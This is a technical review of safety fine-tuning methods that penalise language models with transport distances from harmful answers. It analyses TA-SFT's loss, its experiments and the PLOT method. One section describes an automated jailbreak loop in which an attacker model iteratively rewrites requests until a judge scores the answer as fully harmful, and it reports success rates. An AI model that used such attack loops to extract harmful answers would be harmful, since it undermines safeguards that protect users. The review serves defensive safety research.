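This vector summarises where in embedding space the model's prediction lies. If the model is certain of one token, μ is that token's embedding. If the model spreads its probability over unrelated tokens, their embeddings partly cancel and μ is shorter. For each harmful pair, the loss is the squared distance between the recorded token's embedding and μ, summed over all positions, with a minus sign so that training increases the distance. Over N harmful pairs it is

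$$\mathcal{L}_{EMD}(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big\|\hat e_{y_{i,t}}-\mu_{i,t}\big\|^2$$

The program adds λ times this penalty to the SFT loss and takes one gradient step. Because the penalty sums over positions without dividing by their number, a long harmful response has more weight than a short one.

The calculation takes little compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, computing μ takes about 131 million multiplications per position, as many as the model's output layer already needs to produce the scores.

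How the code averages the losses could matter to anyone who reproduces the method. Lu and colleagues process the 96 pairs in 32 micro-batches of three and accumulate the gradients. With 1,000 harmful pairs among 21,000, only about one micro-batch in seven contains a harmful pair and therefore a penalty. If the code averages each loss within a micro-batch, as training code often does, the penalty would have about a seventh of the strength that the full-batch formula implies at the same λ.

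Lu and colleagues train only LoRA adapters, at rank 8, on the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which bring information from earlier text into each token's representation. The token embeddings therefore stay frozen. If training could change them, the model might increase the distance by moving the vectors apart while still predicting the same words. Lu and colleagues don't specify whether ê comes from the input embedding table or the output layer. The first Llama models keep the two separate, and EMO's argument for why similar tokens lie close together applies to the output layer.

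### Proposition 1 and a tighter bound

The loss uses a lower bound on the earth mover's distance, which let Lu and colleagues avoid the linear programme. They chose a lower bound because they wanted to increase the distance, and the distance can never be smaller than the bound. Earlier lower bounds assumed a pairwise distance that obeys the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance doesn't obey it. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from the first to the last is 1, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the last add up to only about 0.59.

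Their Proposition 1 gives a bound that works without the triangle inequality. With $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ for the mean embeddings of the two distributions, it states that

$$\text{EMD}(P,Q)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2|V|^2}\,\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2$$

The proof starts from the optimal coupling γ and writes its transport cost as half the sum of $\gamma(x,y)\,\|\hat e_x-\hat e_y\|^2$. No entry of γ exceeds 1, so squaring each entry does not increase the sum. Each term is then the squared length of the vector $\gamma(x,y)(\hat e_x-\hat e_y)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these squared lengths is at least the squared length of the summed vectors divided by the number of terms, $|V|^2$. The constraints on γ imply that the vectors sum to $\mu_P-\mu_Q$.

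The factor $1/|V|^2$ makes this bound extremely weak. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is about one billionth. Since $\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2$ is never more than 4, the proposition can never guarantee a distance greater than two billionths, on a scale that runs up to 2. Lu and colleagues drop the constant when they train, which is harmless because λ can absorb it. But the proposition as stated gives little reason to expect the loss to track the distance.

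A better reason is available. It and the derivations in the rest of this section follow from the definitions and are not findings that Lu and colleagues report. The entries of γ add up to 1, so the cost of a coupling is an average: half the expected value of $\|\hat e_x-\hat e_y\|^2$ when x and y come from γ. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a squared length is at least the squared length of the average. It follows at once that

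$$\text{EMD}(P,Q)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2$$

This is the same bound without the $1/|V|^2$, and it holds without the triangle inequality. Half the quantity that TA-SFT increases is therefore a lower bound on the distance for any vocabulary size. For the distributions over "Sure", "Certainly" and "Sorry", whose true distance is 0.21, this bound gives 0.067, while Proposition 1 gives 0.004 even with a vocabulary of four tokens.

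Earlier work on documents also compared mean embeddings. The *WMD Poster* lists a "Word Centroid Distance", the distance between two documents' mean word vectors, as an approximation to the Word Mover's Distance that takes less computation. The Word Centroid Distance has no factor for vocabulary size.

### With one recorded token, no bound is needed

TA-SFT uses a one-hot P, which puts all its probability on the recorded token y. Every unit of Q's probability must therefore come from y, so the linear programme has only one feasible plan and the distance is a weighted sum of costs. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015), which used the distance to train classifiers, proves this for one-hot labels.

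With cosine distance as the cost, and writing $q_k$ for the model's probability of token k, the exact distance is

$$D=\sum_{k\in V}q_k\,\big(1-\cos(\hat e_y,\hat e_k)\big)=1-\hat e_y\cdot\mu$$

This is the average cosine distance between the harmful token and a token drawn from the model. It uses the same μ as the loss in TA-SFT and one dot product, so it takes no more compute. EMO's upper bound reduces to exactly this expression when P is one-hot. The transport plan that Ren and colleagues chose for convenience is then the only possible plan, so their bound equals the distance. Lu and colleagues took the one-hot target from EMO but replaced its formula with a lower bound, which is unnecessary with that target.

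If the embeddings of different tokens were all orthogonal, the transport cost between any two would be 1 and the exact formula would reduce to $D = 1-q_y$, a likelihood penalty that doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Any semantic effect of the distance must therefore come from differences between the cosines.

D is at most 2, so the penalty avoids the unbounded loss that makes gradient ascent collapse. But D is largest when the model puts all its probability on the token least similar to the harmful one, which may well be a fragment of code or a word in another language. The distance doesn't specifically favour refusals. The penalty can make them more likely if they use words unlike those of the harmful answer and the model already gives them fairly high probability. The SFT loss on ordinary data has to keep other tokens from becoming too likely.

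### What the loss rewards besides distance

The squared length in the TA-SFT loss expands into three terms. Since ê has length 1,

$$\|\hat e_y-\mu\|^2=1-2\,\hat e_y\cdot\mu+\|\mu\|^2=2D-\big(1-\|\mu\|^2\big)$$

The quantity $1-\|\mu\|^2$ is the average cosine distance between two tokens drawn independently from the model. It measures how spread out the prediction is in meaning, and is zero when the model is certain of one token. TA-SFT subtracts this quantity, so training can increase the loss's squared length either by moving the prediction away from the harmful token or by making the prediction more concentrated.

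Two distributions at the same distance show the size of this effect. Suppose one model gives probability 0.5 to the harmful token and 0.5 to a token at right angles to it. The average distance from harm, D, is 0.5, and the squared length is also 0.5. Suppose another model is certain of a single token whose cosine with the harmful one is 0.5. D is again 0.5, but the squared length is 1, so the loss scores the concentrated prediction as twice as good.

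A confident refusal is a concentrated prediction, so concentration is not harmful in itself. It becomes a problem when most of a model's probability is on the harmful token and its synonyms at the start of training. A synonym is then near the centre of the distribution, and moving probability to it makes the prediction more concentrated.

### The four tokens again

The likelihood example began with a model that gave 0.60 to "Sure", 0.30 to "Certainly", 0.08 to "Sorry" and 0.02 to "The", with the penalty on "Sure". With the illustrative cosines above, the exact distance is

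$$D=0.30\times0.1+0.08\times0.8+0.02\times0.9=0.112$$

A gradient step that increases D changes the score of token k by $q_k(c_k-D)$, where $c_k$ is that token's cosine distance from the harmful token "Sure". A token's score rises if it is farther from "Sure" than the model's average distance, D, and falls if it is nearer. The table compares this step with those from TA-SFT's loss and the unlikelihood loss, all with a step size of 1.

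| Token | Probability | Distance from "Sure" | Step with exact distance | Step with TA-SFT loss | Step with unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (penalised) | 0.60 | 0 | −0.067 | −0.045 | −0.60 |
| Certainly | 0.30 | 0.1 | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.45 |
| Sorry | 0.08 | 0.8 | +0.055 | +0.022 | +0.12 |
| The | 0.02 | 0.9 | +0.016 | +0.004 | +0.03 |

With the exact distance, the score of the synonym "Certainly" falls slightly and that of "Sorry" rises most. With the loss that TA-SFT uses, the score of "Certainly" rises almost as much as that of "Sorry". The difference comes from the loss's reward for concentration. Twice the exact distance alone would change the scores of "Certainly" and "Sorry" by −0.007 and +0.110, and the reward for concentration adds +0.027 and −0.088.

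The columns differ greatly in overall size, which λ would correct for in practice. To compare them more fairly, we can multiply the step for the exact distance by about 12 and the step for the TA-SFT loss by about 15, so that each lowers "Sure" to 0.36, as the unlikelihood step did.

| Token | Before | Unlikelihood | TA-SFT loss | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
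| Certainly | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Sorry | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| The | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

"Certainly" becomes more likely in every column. With the exact distance, its score falls but its probability still rises, because the score of "Sure" falls much further and probabilities must sum to one. The chance of a compliant opening ("Sure" or "Certainly") drops from 0.90 to 0.88 with unlikelihood, 0.84 with the TA-SFT loss and 0.75 with the exact distance. On this first step, the TA-SFT loss that Lu and colleagues chose behaves more like a likelihood penalty than like the distance it stands in for.

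The TA-SFT loss has a larger advantage over unlikelihood in later steps. Suppose training has removed "Sure" entirely and the other three tokens have kept their proportions, so that "Certainly" has probability 0.75, "Sorry" 0.20 and "The" 0.05. The unlikelihood step is now zero for every token because the recorded word is gone, but the model still complies three times out of four. The TA-SFT loss still changes the scores, by −0.089 for "Certainly", +0.080 for "Sorry" and +0.009 for "The". It now lowers the synonym "Certainly", even though no example in the data contains that word. If the other tokens keep their proportions throughout, the synonym's score starts to fall once the probability of "Sure" drops below about 0.25.

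The clearest mechanical difference between the two kinds of penalty is that a likelihood penalty acts only on the recorded words, while the distance penalty goes on to act on tokens with similar meanings. Lu and colleagues say this explains their method's advantage, but the arithmetic supports that explanation only for the later part of training.

These results depend on how similar synonyms are in the model's embeddings. If "Sure" and "Certainly" had a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the first step would raise the score of "Certainly" by 0.080 and the score of "Sorry" by only 0.045, even with the exact distance. The score of "Certainly" falls on that step only if the cosine is above about 0.88. Cosines that high between different words may be uncommon in a real model, and Lu and colleagues don't report the cosines in their model.

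The penalty also barely changes the scores of tokens that the model is almost certain to produce. Under the TA-SFT loss, the harmful token's score changes by $-2q_y\|\hat e_y-\mu\|^2$, and the squared length is tiny when nearly all the probability is on y. If "Sure" had probability 0.99 and one token with an orthogonal embedding had the rest, the change would be about −0.0004, compared with −0.0099 under the exact distance and −0.99 under unlikelihood. This is useful for word endings and grammar, which harmless text needs too. But if a model almost always opens its answer with "Sure", its decision to comply changes slowly at first. The change in the harmful token's score also shrinks to zero as $q_y$ approaches zero, as it does with unlikelihood.

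### Limits built into the distance

The distance uses the same vector for a token in every context. "Kill" has the same embedding in a question about a Python process as in a threat, so its distance to any other token is the same in both. Opposites cause more trouble because they may have similar vectors. For example, a harmful answer might contain "You can" where the model could have written "You cannot". If "can" and "cannot" have a high cosine, switching between them counts as almost no movement, although it turns permission into refusal. Later in training, the penalty could even lower the score of "cannot" because it is close to "can".

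Meaning also usually spans several tokens, but the penalty compares one recorded token with one predicted distribution at a time and sums the results. "Sure" and "Here is how" open equally compliant answers, but the distance at the first position compares only "Sure" and "Here", which may not be especially close. Some tokens are word fragments, and their embeddings mix the meanings of all the words they occur in. A distance between whole responses would avoid this, but it would need a way to represent a whole response and to pass gradients back through it.

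The last limit is that the model predicts every token after the first with the harmful response so far already in its context. If the recorded answer begins "Sure, here is how to pick a" and the next token is "lock", the penalty pushes the prediction away from "lock" and its neighbours. A model could increase the distance by predicting "melon", which would make the sentence harmless but useless. Breaking off to refuse would also help, but the ordinary data contains few answers that turn into refusals halfway, so the SFT loss does little to make that continuation likely.

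In a 100-token harmful response, 99 of the 100 terms are computed with earlier tokens of that response already in the context. These terms could help if an attacker forces the model to begin with a compliant phrase, since the penalty has trained it on such openings. But a model that refuses from the first word never reaches those contexts in normal use. Whether it refuses depends largely on the first few tokens, and the loss gives those tokens no extra weight.

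## Tests of the earth mover's distance penalty

The four-token example shows which way the penalty pushes a prediction, but not whether a trained model ends up safer. Lu and colleagues tested this on the base models Llama 7B, Llama 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each one on 20,000 random pairs from Alpaca plus up to 1,000 harmful pairs. They made four passes through the data for Mistral and three for the others, so training a Llama model with all 1,000 harmful pairs took about 656 steps.

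An Alpaca-tuned copy of each model wrote that model's own set of harmful answers. Lu and colleagues specify on their poster that the prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that includes many attempts to provoke harmful answers. In their timings for the two older Llama models, a training step with the penalty took 1–2% longer than in plain SFT.

### Test prompts and judges

The test used 518 harmful prompts in four sets, following Bianchi and colleagues. I-Malicious contains malicious instructions, I-CoNa asks for hateful statements, I-Controversial covers subjects such as vaccination and immigration, and HarmfulQ contains harmful questions. All of the prompts are direct, undisguised requests.

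Two automatic judges scored the answers. The first was DeBERTa, a small language model trained here to rate harmfulness from 0 to 5. Its average score was still about 0.3 when most answers were safe, so Lu and colleagues could not use it to decide which individual answers were harmful. They used OpenAI's moderation service for that, which returns a score and a yes-or-no flag. They don't specify which judge produced the counts in their tables, but it was almost certainly the moderation flag, since DeBERTa produces only a score.

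The same service had also picked the harmful training examples, so any harm it tends to miss would be absent from both the training data and the counts.

Neither judge checks whether an answer makes sense. Yao and colleagues' models had very low harmful rates because they were writing whitespace, and these judges would probably have passed those answers too. There are some signs that Lu and colleagues' models didn't do this. They wrote good answers to ordinary prompts, and they increasingly refused harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, which suggests that at least some of the safe answers were refusals. But Lu and colleagues don't report that anyone read the answers to the 518 prompts, and reading even a sample of 50 would have shown whether they made sense.

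### The KTO baseline

Most methods that learn from preferences need a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and the TA-SFT data doesn't have such pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad on each response. Lu and colleagues therefore used KTO as a baseline, labelling the harmful answers bad and the Alpaca answers good.

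KTO measures how far training has raised the probability of a response relative to a frozen reference model:

$$r=\log\frac{Q_\theta(y\mid p)}{Q_{ref}(y\mid p)}$$

Its losses for good and bad responses are

$$\ell_{good}=w_g\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z))\big],\qquad \ell_{bad}=w_b\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-r))\big]$$

where $w_g$ and $w_b$ are weights, β is a positive number that the researcher chooses, σ is the same S-shaped function as in ORPO, and z is a baseline that reflects how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference. Lu and colleagues tuned the weights as the KTO paper recommends.

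KTO improved safety less than the two penalties did on all four models, and it also had the lowest scores for ordinary answers. Lu and colleagues attribute these low scores to the reference model. KTO rewards a model for improving on its reference, which here was the untuned base model and so was easy to improve on.

KTO's push on a good answer weakens while that answer is still fairly unlikely. Suppose training raises the probability of every token in a 100-token Alpaca answer from 0.3 to 0.4. Then r is about 29, and with β at 0.1 and z held at zero for simplicity, KTO's push on the answer falls to about a fifth of its starting strength. SFT's push on the score of each recorded token falls only from 0.7 to 0.6.

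Lu and colleagues do not separately explain the poor safety results. The same levelling off may be responsible, because the loss on a bad response also flattens once the response's probability falls well below its starting value. As Yao and colleagues found with gradient ascent, a model can become very unlikely to write the recorded harmful texts and still write other harmful ones.

The comparison also put KTO at a disadvantage. Developers usually apply preference methods after SFT. Lu and colleagues already had an SFT version of every base model, which they had used to write the harmful answers, and they could have used it as both the starting point and the reference for KTO. KTO's failure here is therefore weak evidence against preference methods in general.

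### Harmful answers with 1,000 examples and with 100

The most informative comparison is between the distance penalty and two other methods as the number of safety examples shrinks. NLCL, the likelihood penalty, is trained on the same harmful answers as the distance penalty. Bianchi and colleagues' approach, which Lu and colleagues call Safety-Tuned LLaMAs (STL), replaces those answers with safe ones from a commercial model and uses ordinary SFT. Each number in the table is the total of harmful answers across the four test sets, out of 518.

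| Model | Safety examples | Distance penalty | NLCL | STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| | 500 | 1 | 13 | 27 |
| | 300 | 4 | 12 | 50 |
| | 100 | 5 | 55 | 80 |
| Llama 13B | 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| | 500 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| | 300 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| | 100 | 6 | 74 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | 500 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | 300 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| | 100 | 5 | 62 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
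| | 500 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| | 300 | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| | 100 | 10 | 16 | 88 |

With 1,000 examples, the earth mover's distance penalty showed no visible benefit from measuring meaning. Across all four models, 7 of 2,072 answers were harmful with the distance penalty, compared with 2 with NLCL. Llama 7B had no flagged answers with either penalty after 500 training steps.

With 100 examples, the totals are 26 for the distance penalty, 207 for NLCL and 321 for STL. These totals are the basis for the claim that harmful examples equal to 0.5% of the ordinary data are enough, whereas Bianchi and colleagues had recommended safe examples equal to 3%. The results support the claim for direct requests scored by this judge. The distance penalty's worst result with 100 examples was 10 harmful answers, or about 2%.

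Most of the failures were on I-CoNa, the hate-speech set, which accounts for 266 of STL's 321 harmful answers, 147 of NLCL's 207 and 17 of the distance penalty's 26. Perhaps a random 100 prompts from HH-RLHF contain few instructions to write hateful text, and the distance penalty generalised better from those few. Another possible reason is that the judge, a moderation service, flags an openly hateful sentence more readily than calm instructions for a crime. If so, the counts on the other sets are too low for every method. The distance penalty still had the fewest harmful answers outside I-CoNa, with 9 against 60 for NLCL and 55 for STL.

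Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the four models, is the exception. With 100 examples, the distance penalty left 10 harmful answers and NLCL left 16, and a different choice of 518 prompts could easily produce a gap of that size. Outside I-CoNa the counts were 3 and 4. The published results don't explain why NLCL did so much better on this model than on the others. Llama 3.1 could have had more refusals in its pretraining data, so that even a likelihood penalty might move probability towards them. But then 100 safe responses should also have worked well, and STL left 88 harmful answers on this model, the most in the table. The distance penalty's large advantage over NLCL therefore rests on three models, two of them from the first Llama family.

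### How stable the counts are

More data didn't always mean fewer harmful answers. With the distance penalty, Llama 13B gave 6, 3, 1 and then 3 harmful answers as the number of examples rose from 100 to 1,000, and Mistral gave 5, 7, 3 and then 0. Differences of two or three answers mean little, though.

The result for NLCL on Llama 13B is stranger, with 1 harmful answer after training on 300 examples and 74 after training on 100. There may be a threshold number of examples below which a likelihood penalty stops working, and the jumps on Llama 7B and Mistral make this more plausible. The result may also be partly due to one unlucky run. Lu and colleagues report the spread over repeated measurements for training time, but not for safety or quality. With so few examples, the choice of examples probably matters a good deal, and repeating the training with, say, five different sets of 100 would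 have shown how much.

Lu and colleagues chose the penalty weight by grid search, separately for each model, loss and number of examples, so NLCL wasn't disadvantaged by a weight suited to the distance penalty. But they don't say what the search optimised or mention a separate set of prompts for it. If they picked the weights that gave the fewest harmful answers on the 518 test prompts, the counts make both penalties look somewhat better than they are.

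STL had no such weight to tune. With 100 safe responses among 20,100 pairs, about one pair in 200 concerned safety, and every pair counted equally. The distance penalty's weight on Llama 7B was about eleven times as large with 100 examples as with 1,000. A developer with only 100 safe responses could likewise repeat them or weight them more heavily in the loss. The gap of 5 to 80 on Llama 7B is therefore between a tuned method and an untuned one, and it probably overstates the advantage of harmful examples over safe ones.

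No one appears to have independently replicated any of these results. A replication should be feasible, because the December 2024 preprint by Lu and colleagues links to code and data, and models of this size take little compute to fine-tune.

### Whether meaning explains the lead

Lu and colleagues attribute the distance penalty's advantage over NLCL when data is limited to its effect on synonyms. The results in the table fit this explanation, because a likelihood penalty that needs an example of every wording should be least effective when examples are scarce.

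Besides differing in their use of meaning, the distance penalty adds up a separate term for each token, whereas NLCL uses one probability for the whole response. This could also affect how much a model learns from 100 examples.

Randomly reassigning embeddings among the tokens and training with the same loss would separate these explanations. The formula and the token-by-token sum would stay the same, but the distance between tokens would no longer reflect meaning. If the harmful answers with 100 examples then rose from 5 towards 55, the original reduction would be due to semantics, whereas if they stayed near 5, it would be due to the shape of the loss. The token-level unlikelihood loss would have been another useful baseline, since it also acts at every position but ignores meaning. Lu and colleagues ran neither test, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

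### More data and a broader test

Since the four sets left almost no room for improvement at 1,000 examples, Lu and colleagues also tested on a larger one, OR-Bench-Toxic, which has 655 harmful prompts of ten types. They compared the standard amount of training data with 50,000 Alpaca pairs and 2,500 harmful ones. With the larger amount, harmful answers fell from 1 to 0 for Llama 7B and from 5 to 2 for Llama 13B, while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same.

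Lu and colleagues conclude that more data can improve safety, but a change of one to three answers in 655 is too small to support that. The useful result is that the method's low rate of harmful answers carried over to a broader set of direct requests. However, the test could overlap with the training data if any training prompts came from OR-Bench. The conference paper mentions OR-Bench's automatically generated prompts as a possible source, while the poster names only HH-RLHF. Lu and colleagues don't mention checking for overlap.

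### Quality of ordinary answers

A penalty could make a model safe by making it worse at everything. Lu and colleagues tested for this mainly with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on subjects such as maths, factual questions and conversation. The score is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, preferred the tested model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, which also wrote the Alpaca data used to train the tested models.

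| Model | Plain SFT | Distance penalty | NLCL | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 56.14 | 57.37 | 54.48 | 35.47 |
| Llama 13B | 61.99 | 62.24 | 60.36 | 50.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.81 | 71.06 | 70.42 | 64.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.05 | 73.35 | 69.56 | 61.50 |

The distance penalty scored 0.25 to 1.3 points above plain SFT on every model. With 805 prompts, random variation in the choice of prompts alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 to 1.7 points, so none of these gains means much on its own. A safe reading is that the penalty did no damage that this test could detect. It also beat NLCL on all four models, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. That consistency makes the lead a little more credible, but NLCL itself was never more than 2.5 points below plain SFT.

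These scores come from models trained with 1,000 harmful examples. This is certain for Llama 7B and 13B, because Lu and colleagues repeat the same figures, with that label, in their comparison with the larger dataset. They give no AlpacaEval scores for models trained with 100 examples, where the penalty weight was several times higher. So their results don't show that a developer can get the safety of the 100-example models without damaging the answers. This may well be possible, since the smaller number of examples offsets the higher weight, but nobody seems to have tested it, and it matters for the claim about data.

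Three multiple-choice tests provide a little more evidence. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, scores with the distance penalty were within half a point of plain SFT on every model, for example 78.75% against 78.26% on Llama 7B. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they were 0.1 to 3.9 points higher. Results were mixed on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, with Llama 7B scoring 2.8 points higher than plain SFT and Llama 13B scoring 2.2 points lower.

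KTO's reported PIQA score of 89.11% on Llama 7B looks like a misprint. It is about ten points higher than the other penalties' scores on that model, and KTO's score on Llama 13B is 79.11%.

In all three tests, the testing program takes the listed choice that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. A model could keep these rankings intact and still write badly. KTO's multiple-choice scores were close to those of the other methods, but its written answers were by far the worst, so AlpacaEval is better evidence of quality.

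### Disguised requests

The tests so far used openly harmful requests. In the last part of their appendix, Lu and colleagues tested disguised ones, using a method from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao and colleagues, 2023). An attacker model writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacker uses the score to revise its prompt, and the cycle repeats. GPT-4o, a large commercial model, served as both attacker and judge. The judge scored answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

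Lu and colleagues don't state which base model they attacked or how many harmful requests they used. They appear to have used 46 requests, since the 19.57% success rate is 9 out of 46 and most of the other rates are also whole numbers out of 46. Two of the STL rates fit 45 instead, so one request may have been dropped from those runs. The counts in the table assume these totals.

| Method and number of examples | Attack success rate | Likely count | Mean judge score |
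|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty, 1,000 | 19.57% | 9 of 46 | 6.02 |
| Distance penalty, 500 | 26.09% | 12 of 46 | 7.39 |
| Distance penalty, 300 | 34.78% | 16 of 46 | 8.11 |
| Distance penalty, 100 | 63.04% | 29 of 46 | 9.13 |
| STL, 1,000 | 60.00% | 27 of 45 | 8.91 |
| STL, 500 | 63.04% | 29 of 46 | 8.71 |
| STL, 300 | 73.33% | 33 of 45 | 9.33 |
| STL, 100 | 69.57% | 32 of 46 | 9.07 |

With 1,000 examples, the distance penalty was much more robust than STL. The test used few requests, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance in which requests were chosen. The 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 33% for the distance penalty and about 45% to 73% for STL. This is arguably the study's strongest result for the distance penalty, because the two methods had been fairly close on direct requests with the same number of examples.

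With 100 examples, the advantage disappears. The success rates of 63% and 70% differ by three requests, and the mean judge scores are nearly the same. The claim that 100 harmful examples suffice therefore holds only for direct requests. When the attacker could rewrite requests, a model trained with 100 examples gave fully harmful answers to most of them.

With the distance penalty, results on direct requests improved little beyond 100 training examples, but the attack success rate kept falling up to 1,000. More examples might lower it further. Lu and colleagues had already trained models with 2,500 harmful examples, but they report only those models' results on direct requests.

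The success rate also leaves out much partial compliance. If 9 of the best-defended model's 46 answers scored 10 and the mean was 6.02, then GPT-4o gave the other 37 an average of about 5, even though they counted as failed attacks. A lower threshold for success, such as any score above 5, could have given a much higher rate.

Some of the rise from about 1–2% for direct requests to 63% for disguised ones could come from the change of judge. GPT-4o scores how harmful an answer is, whereas the moderation service only flags certain kinds of text. Without GPT-4o's scores for the answers to direct requests, it's impossible to separate the effect of the disguise from that of the judge.

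The attack experiment also lacks an undefended model, so we can't tell how much the 100 harmful examples helped. If attacks succeeded 95% of the time against an Alpaca-tuned model without any safety examples, the harmful examples did some good, but if the rate were 65%, they did almost none. The experiment also omits NLCL, which might have been just as robust to attack. At 1,000 examples, where the attack results most favour the distance penalty, NLCL had done at least as well on direct requests. The comparison with STL shows that training on harmful answers with this penalty can beat SFT on safe ones, but it can't show whether measuring distance by meaning contributed to the improvement.

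## Transport distances that pull a model towards safe text

Lu and colleagues' penalty increases a model's distance from harmful text, but gibberish is also far from harmful text. Other researchers instead reduce a transport distance, which gives training a definite target. Their methods move probability between tokens, reward scores along a line, or weight between training examples. Whether such a distance reflects meaning depends on the target and on how much each move adds to the distance.

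### Transport compared with KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The usual argument for transport is that KL divergence does not distinguish a near-synonym from an unrelated word, as the earlier example with "Certainly" and "The" showed. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about a picture of a small cat. A reference model favours the answer "cat", one trained model favours "kitten", and another favours "table", which is clearly a bigger change than "kitten".

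The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids KL's infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

JS divergence reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), whenever two distributions have no token in common. If one model is certain of "cat", a model certain of "kitten" is therefore as far from it as a model certain of "table". A transport distance based on token embeddings might be 0.1 for "kitten" and 0.9 for "table". In a real model, the softmax gives every token some probability, so the KL divergence is finite, but it still ignores how similar the tokens are.

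Transport has this advantage only if its cost reflects meaning. If every move between two different tokens costs 1, the distance becomes

$$\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

which is called the total variation distance. "Kitten" and "table" are then equally far from "cat" again, at a distance of 1. Comparing a method with this version of itself is a simple way to find out how much the embeddings contribute.

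### PLOT: a target made from token counts

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PLOT*, add a transport term to an existing fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{vanilla}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{PLOT}$$

The first term can be the SFT loss or a preference loss such as DPO. The second term is the cost of moving probability from the model's next-token distribution to a target distribution. The experiments use α = 8.

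The target comes from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zhu and colleagues count how often each token occurs in all the preferred answers and in all the rejected ones, convert the counts to frequencies, and subtract:

$$\text{diff}_i=f_i^{+}-f_i^{-}$$

One would expect "sorry" to have a positive difference in safety data and "Sure" a negative one. The idea comes from an earlier method, *DEFT* (2026), which multiplies these differences by the model's log-probabilities and uses the sum as a reward. Transport needs a proper distribution without negative values, so PLOT subtracts the lowest difference, m, from every token's difference and rescales the results to sum to one:

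$$P_i=\frac{\text{diff}_i-m}{\sum_j(\text{diff}_j-m)}$$

This target is the same at every position of every answer, whatever the prompt.

For the cost of moving probability from token i to token j, PLOT uses the difference between the lengths of their embeddings:

$$c_{ij}=\big|\,\|e_i\|-\|e_j\|\,\big|$$

Each token is now a point on a line, and on a line the cheapest plan needs no linear programme. Sort the tokens by length, $x_1\le x_2\le\dots\le x_n$, and let $F_Q(x_i)$ and $F_P(x_i)$ be the total probability that the model and the target give to tokens of length $x_i$ or less. The difference between these totals is the amount of probability that has to cross the gap to the next token, so the distance is

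$$\mathcal{L}_{PLOT}=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big|F_Q(x_i)-F_P(x_i)\big|\,(x_{i+1}-x_i)$$

For example, take three tokens with lengths 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the target assigns each a third, about 0.37 of the probability has to move across the first gap in length and 0.23 across the second. The loss is 0.37 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.3, or about 0.14. The calculation adds little time to training, as a DPO run that took 487 seconds took 501 with PLOT.

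### What these formulas imply

Zhu and colleagues write that their transport cost makes PLOT favour moves between tokens that are close in meaning. The two derivations below cast doubt on this. They follow from the paper's formulas, but the paper does not report them.

The transport cost depends on the lengths of the embeddings but not on their directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1, but both have length 5, so the cost of moving probability between them is zero. If "Sure" and "Sorry" have embeddings of equal length, the loss stays the same however the model divides its probability between them. Nearly identical vectors have nearly equal lengths, so the cost of moving probability between close synonyms is low, but it is just as low between many unrelated tokens.

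The target also retains very little of the preference data. Both sets of frequencies sum to one, so the differences sum to zero and the denominator in the formula for $P_i$ is simply $n|m|$. The target is therefore

$$P_i=\frac1n\left(1+\frac{\text{diff}_i}{|m|}\right)$$

Any token equally common in both sets of answers, including every token that occurs in neither, gets exactly 1/n. For a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3.2, that is about 0.0008%.

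We can estimate how far the other tokens depart from this using figures from *DEFT*, which reports how its training changed the frequency of tokens in a model's output. "Sorry" rose by 0.066 percentage points, "Sure" fell by 0.034, and "if" fell by 0.088, the largest reported fall. If we use these figures as a plausible stand-in for PLOT's own differences, the target probability is 1.75/n for "sorry" and 0.61/n for "Sure", or about 0.0014% and 0.0005%. A model that is about to refuse may give "sorry" a probability tens of thousands of times higher.

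The whole target is close to uniform, with a total variation distance from the uniform distribution of at most $1/(n|m|)$, which is less than 1% with these figures. If the lowest difference were further from zero, the target would be even closer to uniform.

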